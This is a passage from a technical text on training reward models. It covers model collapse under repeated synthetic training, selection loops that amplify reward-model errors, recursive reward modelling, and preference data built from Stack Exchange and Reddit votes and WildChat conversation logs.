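| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.165 |

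The middle column keeps growing, though slowly. Increasing the amount of data quickly enough with each generation can stop the growth. In this example, training generation i on i² batches would restore the limit of 0.165. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies such schedules more generally and finds that the data must grow even faster if the fitting method has a consistent bias.

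Accumulation limits the damage here, but the first model, trained only on 111 human scores, is still better than every later one. After ten generations, the accumulated data contains 1,110 scores. If people had supplied all of them, the same formula would give an error of 0.009, about a seventeenth of the 0.155 reached with accumulation. The model-made scores add no new information about what people think, so training on them can only preserve or degrade what was learned from the first 111.

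This limit on error seems to hold widely. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove it for a large family of standard statistical models, and *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* reports the same difference between deleting and keeping old data in three other settings. But a model whose error is bounded can still lose variety. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on accumulating pictures of faces, the models kept producing both men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

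Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it is more realistic to assume that data accumulates, because old web data remains available after a model is trained. They expect models to lose some rare kinds of data, but they don't expect average error to grow without limit. Their argument concerns pretraining on web text, and it is weaker for reward models. Judgements of an old policy's outputs become less useful as the policy changes, so a developer has a reason to drop them. Dropping them is harmless if people judge the new outputs, but if a model judges them, the developer is replacing old data with AI output rather than adding to it.

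### How much harm a small share can do

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion: even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, meaning that it doesn't come from the real source, a model can stop improving however much data the developer adds. They also start from linear regression. A fraction p of the examples follows slightly wrong weights, and c² measures how far the predictions from those weights are from the truth, as an average squared gap. With n examples in total, and n much larger than d, the error is approximately

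$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data shrinks σ²d/n towards zero but doesn't change p²c². With plenty of data, least squares converges to a weighted average of the right weights and the wrong ones, so its predictions are off by p times the gap, which gives p²c² when squared.

With ten features, unit noise and c² = 1, the error can never fall below 0.0001 if 1% of the data is synthetic. A developer with a million examples would have an error of 0.00011, eleven times the 0.00001 it would have if all the examples came from people. With 10,000 examples, the sampling error is 0.001, and the synthetic data adds only a tenth to it. So a 1% share matters mainly to developers with a lot of data. A 30% share adds 0.09, far more than the sampling error in either case.

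Dohmatob and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both be right because their assumptions differ in two ways:

- **Where the mistakes come from.** In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data comes from a source that stays wrong by the same amount, however much data there is. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, it comes from models whose mistakes are random noise, and averaging over many batches dilutes the noise of each.
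- **What counts as collapse.** Dohmatob and colleagues count an error that stops falling. By that standard the accumulating models in the table above have collapsed too, since their error settles near 0.165 while their training data keeps growing.

Dohmatob and colleagues also relax the assumption that the source is permanently wrong. Suppose each generation trains on a mixture, with a share p from the latest model and the rest from people. That model then passes on only part of its mistake, so the original gap fades. The error settles at 1/(1 − p²) times the ordinary sampling error, or 1.33 times if half the data is synthetic, and it falls again as the developer adds data. They doubt that mixing is practical, because it requires a lot of human data and a reliable way to tell it from synthetic data. In their experiments, mixing also did worse than training on the human data alone.

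A reward model trained on AI-written labels could face either kind of mistake. More labels will average out the labelling model's random mistakes, but they won't correct a consistent preference for long answers over short ones, because labels with that bias behave like the wrong weights. Real reward models are far more complicated than linear regression, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes tests on large language models whose results contradict some of the claims about collapse.

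### When somebody chooses which outputs to keep

The loops described so far train each model on everything the previous one produced, but in practice people usually keep the outputs they like. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices without a reward model.

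Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what this selection does. In their account, the current model produces several outputs, and a judge picks one with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options. The next model trains only on the winners. If the judge chooses from a very large number of outputs, and the next model reproduces its training data perfectly, then each output's probability changes by a simple rule:

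$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \times \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ over current outputs}}$$

Here r(x) is the reward of output x, and t is the round number. Outputs with an above-average value of eʳ become more common, and those below average become rarer. Suppose half of a model's answers have reward 1 and half have reward 0. The odds in favour of an answer with reward 1 grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every round. After five rounds the odds are about 148 to 1, so more than 99% of the answers have reward 1.

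Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of eʳ rises every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until only the highest-reward outputs remain. The variance is then zero, so the improvement stops. Some variety can survive, because outputs that share the top reward keep their original proportions to one another. But selection can't add outputs that the original model never produced, so such a loop wouldn't discover a Move 37 that was missing from the start.

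The rule also implies that t rounds of selection produce the same model as one run of ordinary RLHF with the penalty strength β set to 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one run with β = 0.1, the strength that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. People who share only the AI pictures they like unintentionally help train the next generator to make more of what they like.

Ferbach and colleagues tried this with a generator of small pictures in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. Each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it thought most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any category, but the classifier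 was more confident about some than others, and the proportions of the ten categories became steadily more unequal.

Real data limited the drift. When two-thirds of each round's training data came from the original pictures, the proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. If the judge chooses between two outputs at a time and winners make up one-third of the training data, the KL divergence between the model and the original data provably never exceeds 0.69, however many rounds follow, whereas RLHF policies can exceed 25. With four outputs, the guarantee holds only if winners make up less than a quarter of the data.

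### How a small error in the reward model grows

In this theory, the judge's preferences define the reward. If the judge is a reward model, the loop amplifies the model's errors along with what it gets right. Something like this has already happened with images. Ferbach and colleagues report that the LAION-Aesthetics datasets contain AI-generated pictures selected by a reward model, which had learned from the ratings of mostly Western, educated people.

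A made-up example shows how quickly an error can grow. Suppose a policy gives two answers to a question, A and B, equally often. People like them equally, but the reward model scores A higher by ln 2 (about 0.69), perhaps because A has a confident tone. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this modest error leads the reward model to predict that 67% of people will prefer A, instead of 50%.

When the reward model selects from many samples, the odds in favour of A double each round, because e^(ln 2) = 2. They start at 1:1 and reach 1024:1 after ten rounds. By then the policy almost never gives answer B, even though nobody ever preferred A. If the reward model chooses between only two samples at a time, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 each round and reach about 42:1 after ten.

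The average score rises throughout, as with Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Held-out comparisons might not reveal it either if A's confident tone was rare in the original data.

Fresh human labels on the policy's current outputs stop the odds from growing. People who compare A with B choose each about half the time, so the reward model learns to score them equally. Selection then multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, which leaves the odds unchanged. If the labels arrive after three rounds, the odds stay at 8:1. To reverse the earlier growth, the developer can retrain the original model with the corrected scores, or mix in data from the original model as Ferbach and colleagues did.

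The timing of these labels matters a great deal. About 100 direct comparisons of A with B would be enough to expose the error. If the reward model were right, about 67 people would choose A. If the answers were equally good, about 50 would, and chance would typically shift that count by only about five. But the developer has to find the pairs first. If people judge random pairs of the policy's outputs, the number of pairs needed to get 100 comparisons of A with B grows as B disappears:

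| Rounds of selection | Odds of A to B | Random pairs that contain both | Pairs needed for 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% | 200 |
| 3 | 8:1 | 20% | about 500 |
| 10 | 1024:1 | 0.2% | about 51,000 |

A developer who already suspected the confident tone could pair the two answers on purpose, but these errors cause the most trouble when nobody suspects them. This is another reason to collect judgements throughout training. Labels from an AI system would help only if it didn't share the preference for A, since otherwise it would confirm the original score every time.

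### When models help to train other models

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which each generation of agents would help people evaluate the next, creating a loop with judges at every level. Each assistant's task must be simpler than the one it helps to evaluate. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gave the example of a system that designs computer chips. No person could check the whole design, but one assistant could report on the chip's speed and another on how hot it gets, and people could judge each report separately.

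The 2018 proposal left open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from level to level. To make them shrink instead, Leike and colleagues suggested using several assistants at once, or training some to look for the others' errors. They argued that if developers could keep the errors within bounds, people could trust the whole hierarchy by a kind of mathematical induction, where trust in each level would justify trust in the next. In the interview a year later, Leike said that each level might be less accurate than the one below because its training signal would be slightly off, and that his team hadn't yet done much work on how the errors would build up.

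The results on repeated training give a partial answer if we treat each level as another generation. Suppose people at each level rely on assistants for a share p of the evaluation and on their own judgement for the rest. Under the formula that Dohmatob and colleagues derived, random errors settle at 1/(1 − p²) times the error of a single level. That is 1.33 times if people do half the work, 5.3 times if they do a tenth and about 50 times if they do a hundredth. If people do none of it above the lowest level, the errors grow linearly, as they did under replacement. Leike and colleagues expected people's share to shrink as the systems became more capable, which moves p towards 1.

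Linear growth in error may be tolerable, since Leike thought three to five levels would be enough for many tasks, and five levels would make the error about five times as large. Errors that training selects for are more dangerous. If each of five levels added ln 2 to the reward for the same flaw, the odds in its favour would double each time, from even odds to 32:1.

This comparison is only an analogy, because the theorems describe a system that learns the same task repeatedly. In recursive reward modelling each level has a different task, and an error may change form as it moves up. If an assistant fails to mention that a chip overheats, the people evaluating the chip receive a report that omits the problem rather than a slightly noisy score, and the system that designs the chips learns that heat doesn't matter. Leike and colleagues had warned that a system might push any aspect the evaluation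 neglects in an undesirable direction. For their induction to work, mistakes of this kind would have to get smaller from one level to the next, and the theorems about repeated training don't show that they do.

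## Experiments with votes and edits from public websites

People who vote on a forum answer mean to judge it, so a vote is explicit feedback and takes less guesswork to interpret than a user copying a chatbot's answer. But voters don't usually choose between two answers directly, so researchers have to build the comparison afterwards from votes that different people cast at different times.

### How a vote becomes a preference pair

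On the physics board of Stack Exchange, a network of moderated question-and-answer sites, someone asked whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity. One reply said yes, explained in a paragraph that everything with mass has gravity, and scored 4. Another also began with yes, but digressed for several paragraphs into how planets lose their spin, and scored 0. To make a preference pair, a researcher uses the question as the prompt and labels the first reply as better than the second.

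In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on this pair and about 15 million others from the same network. For each question, they randomly drew two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). They counted an asker's acceptance of a reply as one extra upvote. Most questions have only one reply and many replies have no votes, so much of the network yields no pairs.

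Researchers at Anthropic had used a coarser rule four years earlier. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave a reply with u upvotes the score

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + u)\big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, replies with 3 and 4 upvotes both score 2, so they are not paired, though Wang and colleagues would have paired them.

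### What else a vote records

An answer near the top of the page gets more readers and therefore more votes, which keep it near the top. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared real voting data with an experiment that showed people answers in an arbitrary order. The chance that people chose an answer depended on its position in almost the same way in both, and moving up one place could nearly double it. The votes still held some information about quality. After averaging over positions, the researchers found that the same answers were popular whether people saw two or eight. They suggested that sites shuffle answers and hide scores at first, but a developer reusing old votes can't go back and do that.

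An author's reputation and an answer's earlier votes also affect how people vote. These effects are hard to measure because good answers tend to come from respected authors and to attract early votes. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate these effects from answer quality using instrumental variables. An instrument changes, for example, an answer's position on the page but can affect its votes only through that position, so any resulting change in votes must come from position. On Stack Exchange sites, an ordinary regression underestimated the effect of an author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and the effect of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. It overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. A developer who used the ordinary estimates to correct old votes would leave in much of the advantage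 of famous authors and high positions.

The asker's approval also attracts votes. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) models five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange communities and finds that voters favour an answer more after the asker accepts it, especially when there are many answers. Both pairing rules above give accepted answers a bonus, so acceptance counts twice, directly and through the votes it attracts.

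People on Reddit, a general discussion site, vote for many reasons, and a good joke can easily outscore a useful reply. Dev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged 400 pairs of images without seeing scores or rankings. Reddit scores did not predict their preferences very well.

### Stanford Human Preferences

Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford built a dataset of 385,563 preference pairs from Reddit that tries to remove some of these distortions. They kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. Suppose a comment from nine in the morning has 40 points and one from noon has 60. The noon comment goes into the dataset as the better one because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the morning comment had scored higher, the researchers would have dropped the pair, because its lead might have come from exposure alone.

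The pairs come from 18 communities chosen to limit jokes. In these communities, which include ones for cooking, legal advice and engineering, people ask questions and value helpful answers. Each post needed a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2. All the posts date from before 2023, which excludes nearly everything that people could have written with ChatGPT.

The timestamp rule doesn't remove the effect of visible scores. Reddit shows each comment's score, and people who see a high score are more likely to upvote the comment. The researchers warn that the labels might have been different if people had voted independently, and that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. The rule may also introduce its own pattern, because the preferred comment is always the later one, and later comments may differ from earlier ones in length or in how much they build on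 what others wrote.

A reward model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) predicted 72.8% of the held-out choices, and one with 780 million predicted 72.0%. The Stanford researchers advise against using such a model on an unrelated subject, because one trained on cooking votes does poorly on votes about cars. They also recommend training on pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score.

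Researchers still use the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes experiments on four of its subject areas, with the smaller of the two reward models as the grader. That grader learned partly from votes in the same dataset, so a high grade shows agreement with Reddit's voters and can't replace fresh human judgement.

### Votes first, then a small set of comparisons

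Askell and colleagues ran the first large test of whether votes can reduce the number of purpose-made comparisons. They added a stage, preference model pretraining, between a model's ordinary training on text and its fine-tuning, the final training on a small specialised dataset. The extra stage used three sources:

- **Stack Exchange:** 5.8 million pairs of answers, scored by the rule above.
- **Reddit:** 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that were identical except for the last comment. The thread whose last comment had more upvotes was the better one.
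- **Wikipedia:** 1.4 million pairs from edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text as the better version.

The Wikipedia pairs come from edits rather than votes. When an editor undoes vandalism, the researcher can see both versions of the passage the editor chose between, whereas with most recorded behaviour the researcher has to guess the options. But these choices are often easy, and learning to tell an encyclopaedia entry from vandalism teaches a reward model little about which of two decent answers is better.

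The researchers then fine-tuned models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven tasks. One used people's comparisons of summaries, the closest of the seven to ordinary RLHF data. The others were HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a story, and five sets of ethical questions. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on all three sources substantially improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, pretraining still helped the large models, but less, as the theory predicts.

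Askell and colleagues also compared two ways of pretraining on pairs of answers. One trained the model to rank the better answer above the worse one. The other, which worked better, treated each answer separately. It trained the model to score the better answer higher with the word "good" in front of it than with "bad", and the worse answer higher with "bad". Compared with pretraining on rankings, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

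Their explanation is that a ranking learned from forum votes has to be partly unlearned when the new task needs a different ranking. They tested this with made-up symbols in an arbitrary order, pretraining models on versions of the order scrambled to different degrees. The more they scrambled it, the worse the ranking transferred. Good-or-bad labels transferred worse than a lightly scrambled ranking but better than a heavily scrambled one.

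Pretraining on votes helped reliably only when the model learned to write the better answer in each pair as well as to score answers. When the model learned only to score, pretraining helped with very small fine-tuning sets, but as the sets grew it eventually did worse than no pretraining. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to score answers picks up shallow cues such as length and word frequency.

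### Replacing the worse answer with a model's

Askell and colleagues also tried an easier way to get pairs, which doesn't require votes on the worse text. They trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better Reddit comments, then replaced the worse comment in each pair with text from this model. This method could make a pair from any good piece of human writing.

Reward models pretrained on these pairs did much better on HellaSwag and somewhat better on the summaries than models pretrained on pairs of human comments. Results on the ethical questions were mixed. The likely cause, according to the researchers, is that language models wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, but none of the ethics material. A reward model that had learned to recognise machine-written text would have an advantage on the first two tasks without being any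 better at judging quality.

That matters for RLHF, where the policy writes every answer that the reward model scores. The labelling also relies on a person's text being better than the model's. That was a reasonable assumption for a small model in 2021, but the best chatbots in 2026 write better answers than many forum users. Applying the same rule to the chatbots' answers would often label the better answer as the worse one, as automatic labelling did in Breakout.

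### WorldPM: comparing three sites

Askell and colleagues studied how votes help later fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, asked how much a reward model can learn from votes alone, and whether it keeps improving with more of them. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, including the question-and-answer site Quora.

The table below shows how often each model picked the better answer on five sets of tests, where guessing would score 50%. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The "correct answers" row uses questions with known solutions. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for RMB, and people then checked them. RewardBench and RM-Bench both cover a mix of chat, reasoning and safety. ArmoRM is an existing reward model of similar size, included for comparison.

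| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, maths board only | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Correct answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange did better than the other two sites on every test. The theory predicted that votes by knowledgeable people would be more useful, and the site's strict moderation probably helps too. The pairing rule used only votes, so Reddit's poor results may partly reflect distortions that a timestamp rule would have reduced.

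Training on the maths board worked about as well as training on the whole network, and Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over between subjects. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford advice, because the two groups measured different things. The Stanford researchers tested whether votes about cooking predict votes about cars, while Wang and colleagues used a larger model and tested whether votes about maths predict the labels in general benchmarks. A model could learn from maths answers to favour complete and careful replies without learning what mechanics value.

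Wang and colleagues also disagree with Stanford about large margins. They trained separate models on pairs whose scores differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more, and found that wider gaps were not consistently better. The model trained on the narrowest gap did worst on RewardBench (79.9, against 85.2 for the widest) and best on RM-Bench (75.2, against 71.1). Herding could explain this, because voters who follow earlier votes can turn a small lead into a large one without judging quality themselves.

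### Cleaning votes with another reward model

Wang and colleagues first assumed that forum votes were full of mistakes, so they dropped every pair on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. This raised the RewardBench score of the model trained on Quora pairs from 69.0 to 85.4, but that of the Stack Exchange model only from 84.4 to 84.9. They then trained models on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs. The model trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement picked the better answer in RewardBench only 16% of the time, so it had learned something close to the reverse of the usual preferences.

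They concluded that filtering mainly copies the older model's preferences into the new one, and that developers should keep contradictory votes as real human preferences. The warning about copying is sound, since with the filter an AI system determines which human judgements count. The defence of the discarded votes is less convincing, because a model trained on the strongly disputed pairs preferred the incorrect answer to questions with known solutions about 65% of the time. This suggests that many of those votes were mistakes. But dropping the disputed pairs improved Stack Exchange's score on those questions by only two points, so a developer loses little by leaving them in.

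### Fifteen million pairs

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all the Stack Exchange pairs they could collect, using each pair once. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 tests of three kinds.

On tests where a polished answer contains a hidden flaw, such as a factual error or a drift off topic, the loss fell steadily as the data grew, for models of every size. It followed a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about the same proportion. This is encouraging because policies tend to find such answers during training.

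On six tests with known answers, the results depended on model size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The middle one improved slightly on a coding test and on following instructions, but got worse on harder tests, including graduate-level science. The largest improved on all six.

Training on more votes did not improve results on tests of subjective preference at any size, and in some cases the loss rose. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and labels from GPT-4.

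The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, though one sudden drop is weak evidence for that.

### Why more votes didn't teach taste

The flat trend matters because agreement with human taste seems to best predict whether a reward model is useful. Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) trained the same chatbot nine times, each time using a different reward model to choose the training examples. They put the resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. A reward model's agreement with earlier Arena votes best predicted how well its chatbot did, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Accuracy on questions with known answers was a weaker predictor, and among these strong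 reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse chatbots. The study compared only nine reward models, and Arena voters supplied both the predictor and the result. Even so, it makes the Arena row in the table above more informative than the RewardBench row, where votes look most impressive.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains the flat trend. Crowds and AI judges often favour long, heavily formatted answers. Early in training, the reward model also relied on length. It was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of pairs in which the shorter answer had won. More data raised the lower figure without reducing the higher one. As the model relied less on length, its score would fall on any test whose judges still rewarded length.

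To check the effect of style, they fitted the test labels with a formula that combined the model's scores with differences in length, lists, headings and bold type. After accounting for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on the human tests, but more training pairs still brought no improvement, which the researchers leave as an open question. Style can't be the whole explanation, because it made little difference to the results on HelpSteer2, where the loss also failed to fall.

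Disagreement among people limits how often any model can agree with them, but the gains from adding Stack Exchange pairs levelled off below that limit. A 7-billion-parameter model agreed with Arena voters 62.8% of the time after training on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% after 2 million. A model of the same size trained on 800,000 pairs from a public collection of preference data reached 65.5%, and one with 72 billion parameters reached 67.6%.

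Part of the problem could be that the Bradley–Terry loss penalises overconfidence. A model that becomes more confident about Stack Exchange votes could get a worse loss on chatbot votes even if it ranks every pair the same way. The formula for style also rescales the scores, which should correct for this, but the trend stayed flat.

The results fit better with the explanation that Stack Exchange voters and Arena users judge answers differently. Stack Exchange voters favour answers that solve a stated problem. Arena users also respond to tone and to how well a reply suits an open-ended request. Answers on a technical forum may seldom differ in those ways, in which case millions more votes would teach a reward model little about either quality.

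If this explanation is right, models trained on votes about matters of taste should learn taste. *LitBench* (2025) offers some support. Its judges of creative writing were trained on upvotes for Reddit stories, and the strongest general-purpose AI judges only began to approach their performance. People's ratings of new AI-written stories suggested that the judges' skill carried over from human-written stories. The paper acknowledges that it assumes upvotes reflect preference, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

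### How much labelling the votes replace

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned their vote-trained models on three datasets and compared them with models that had not been pretrained on votes. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model without and with this pretraining.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
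| Maths | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Coding | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Polished but flawed answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The paper reports these gains as relative percentages, so it gives the rise from 69.9 to 77.2 in maths as 10%. Most gains shrink as the fine-tuning set grows, as they did for Askell and colleagues. Model size again matters, and with 7,000 pairs, votes added seven points to the largest model's maths score but less than one point to the 7-billion-parameter model's.

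The table also gives a rough estimate of how many labelled pairs the votes can replace. The large model trained on votes and 7,000 pairs agreed with Arena voters more often than the one trained on 100,000 pairs without votes (66.7% against 65.1%), and it did better in maths too. On that comparison, the votes replaced more than 90,000 labelled pairs. The estimate is generous, because the datasets differ in quality as well as size. Trained annotators rated the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs under strict guidelines, while GPT-4 rated the 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, although Wang and colleagues describe all three datasets as human preference data. Even without votes, the model trained on the 7,000 pairs agreed with Arena voters almost as often as the one trained on 100,000. A fairer test would fine-tune on samples of different sizes from a single dataset. The model trained on 800,000 pairs without votes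 agreed with Arena voters more often than the one trained on votes and 7,000 pairs, at 68.1%.

Training on more votes had diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the large model already trained on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, and most of the gain came from the first 5 million. Further pairs kept improving accuracy on questions with known answers, while the subjective results fluctuated.

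The improvement is also largest on tasks where developers need reward models least. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now check most maths and code with programs, and many facts by looking them up, so reward models matter most for subjective qualities. They expect better ways of collecting judgements on these qualities to help more than additional votes would.

### Training a policy on the results

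Wang and colleagues also trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the company's own preference data, one of them after pretraining on votes, and used each to train a policy. The policy trained with the reward model pretrained on votes scored higher on all five internal tests, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on coding. It gained 4.6 points on creative writing, which is surprising given the flat trend and suggests that votes can help a reward model learn taste from later labels even if they teach little of it directly. But AI systems judged most of these tests, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the new policy's answers.

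The choice of judge can change the conclusion. In another test, a chatbot wrote 256 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. As the reward model learned from more votes, it picked shorter answers. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is told to value concise answers, results kept improving up to 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which only asks for the best answer from a human point of view, the large model did best after 600,000 pairs.

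*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) found that better prediction of votes can lead to a worse policy. It trained story-writing models using judges that had learned from votes on human-written Reddit stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than the others on a fixed set of stories, but worse as a training signal. The paper measured success mainly with a larger model trained on the same kind of votes, and says that agreement with this model wouldn't establish how good people would find the stories.

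The paper also raises a possibility it doesn't test. As the policy's stories become less like the human ones that Reddit users voted on, the trained judges may increasingly share the preferences of the language models they started from. Reddit's voters would then influence only the early part of training, and after that the policy would learn an older model's preferences.

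## Experiments with logs of people talking to chatbots

Votes on forum answers are judgements of text that people wrote, but a reward model has to score text from a chatbot. Conversation logs are closer to that job because the answers in them come from models that people used. They are also plentiful and cheap, since a company that runs a chatbot collects them as people use it, without paying labellers.

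Researchers outside the chatbot companies mostly work with two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the Arena conversations as shorter and odder, and WildChat as closer to what people need from a chatbot day to day.

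### What users write next

A user's next message to a chatbot may be a reaction to its last answer or a new request. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 of these follow-up messages from WildChat, and a language model labelled 82% of them neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The rest were relevant follow-up questions.

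Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found far more feedback than Peng and colleagues did. They found it in 30 of the 34 second messages, and in 85 of the 86 messages they labelled from the fifth onwards. The sample is small, but much of the gap comes from how the two groups defined feedback. Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request, or a request for missing information, as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues required explicit criticism or a pointed-out mistake.

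Even a clear complaint may be weak evidence of the quality of the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The recipe may have been excellent for most people who would ask that question. Don-Yehiya et al. filtered complaints with another language model, which classified only 47.9% of those in real conversations as ones that should apply to everyone who makes the same request. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

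Language models also misread reactions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find feedback in their hand-labelled conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually did. Newer models probably do better. Peng and colleagues used a larger model and found little noise in the 100 final examples they checked.

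### From reactions to scores

Peng and colleagues turned WildChat into training data for a reward model, WildReward, in five steps:

1. **Filtering.** They kept English and Chinese conversations and dropped requests that needed images, web searches or documents the model couldn't see. They also removed very short answers and conversations with a history of more than 20 turns.
2. **Sorting.** The model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, put each reaction into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement ("Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?") and clear satisfaction.
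3. **Recovering hidden approval.** If a neutral message came within two turns of a positive one and was about a similar subject, they relabelled it as positive. This added 12,310 examples and increased the positive ones by 29%. They checked 20 cases, and 18 supported the rule.
4. **Correcting unfair complaints.** Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. The labelling model looked for these cases among the negative reactions, and the researchers corrected 572.
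5. **Discarding the rest.** They dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

The Bradley–Terry loss needs two answers to the same prompt, and a log usually has one. Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression instead, which learns from labels that have an order. Their labels y run from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). For each answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and training minimises

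$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\ln P(y>k) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\ln\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big]$$

where 𝟙(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 if it isn't. The final score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

which is the average label that the model expects. Suppose a user pointed out an error, so y is 2, and the model had estimated the three probabilities as 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or 0.72, and the score is 2.4. Most of the loss comes from the middle term, because the model gave a 40% chance to a positive reaction that didn't happen.

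A WildReward score of 3.5 predicts a pleased user whatever the prompt was, whereas a Bradley–Terry score has meaning only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt. Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on 948 held-out WildChat reactions, and it separated accepted from rejected answers better than reward models trained on pairs. WildReward had an advantage, because the test reactions came from the same logs as its training data and were sorted in much the same way.

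### How much of a label is human

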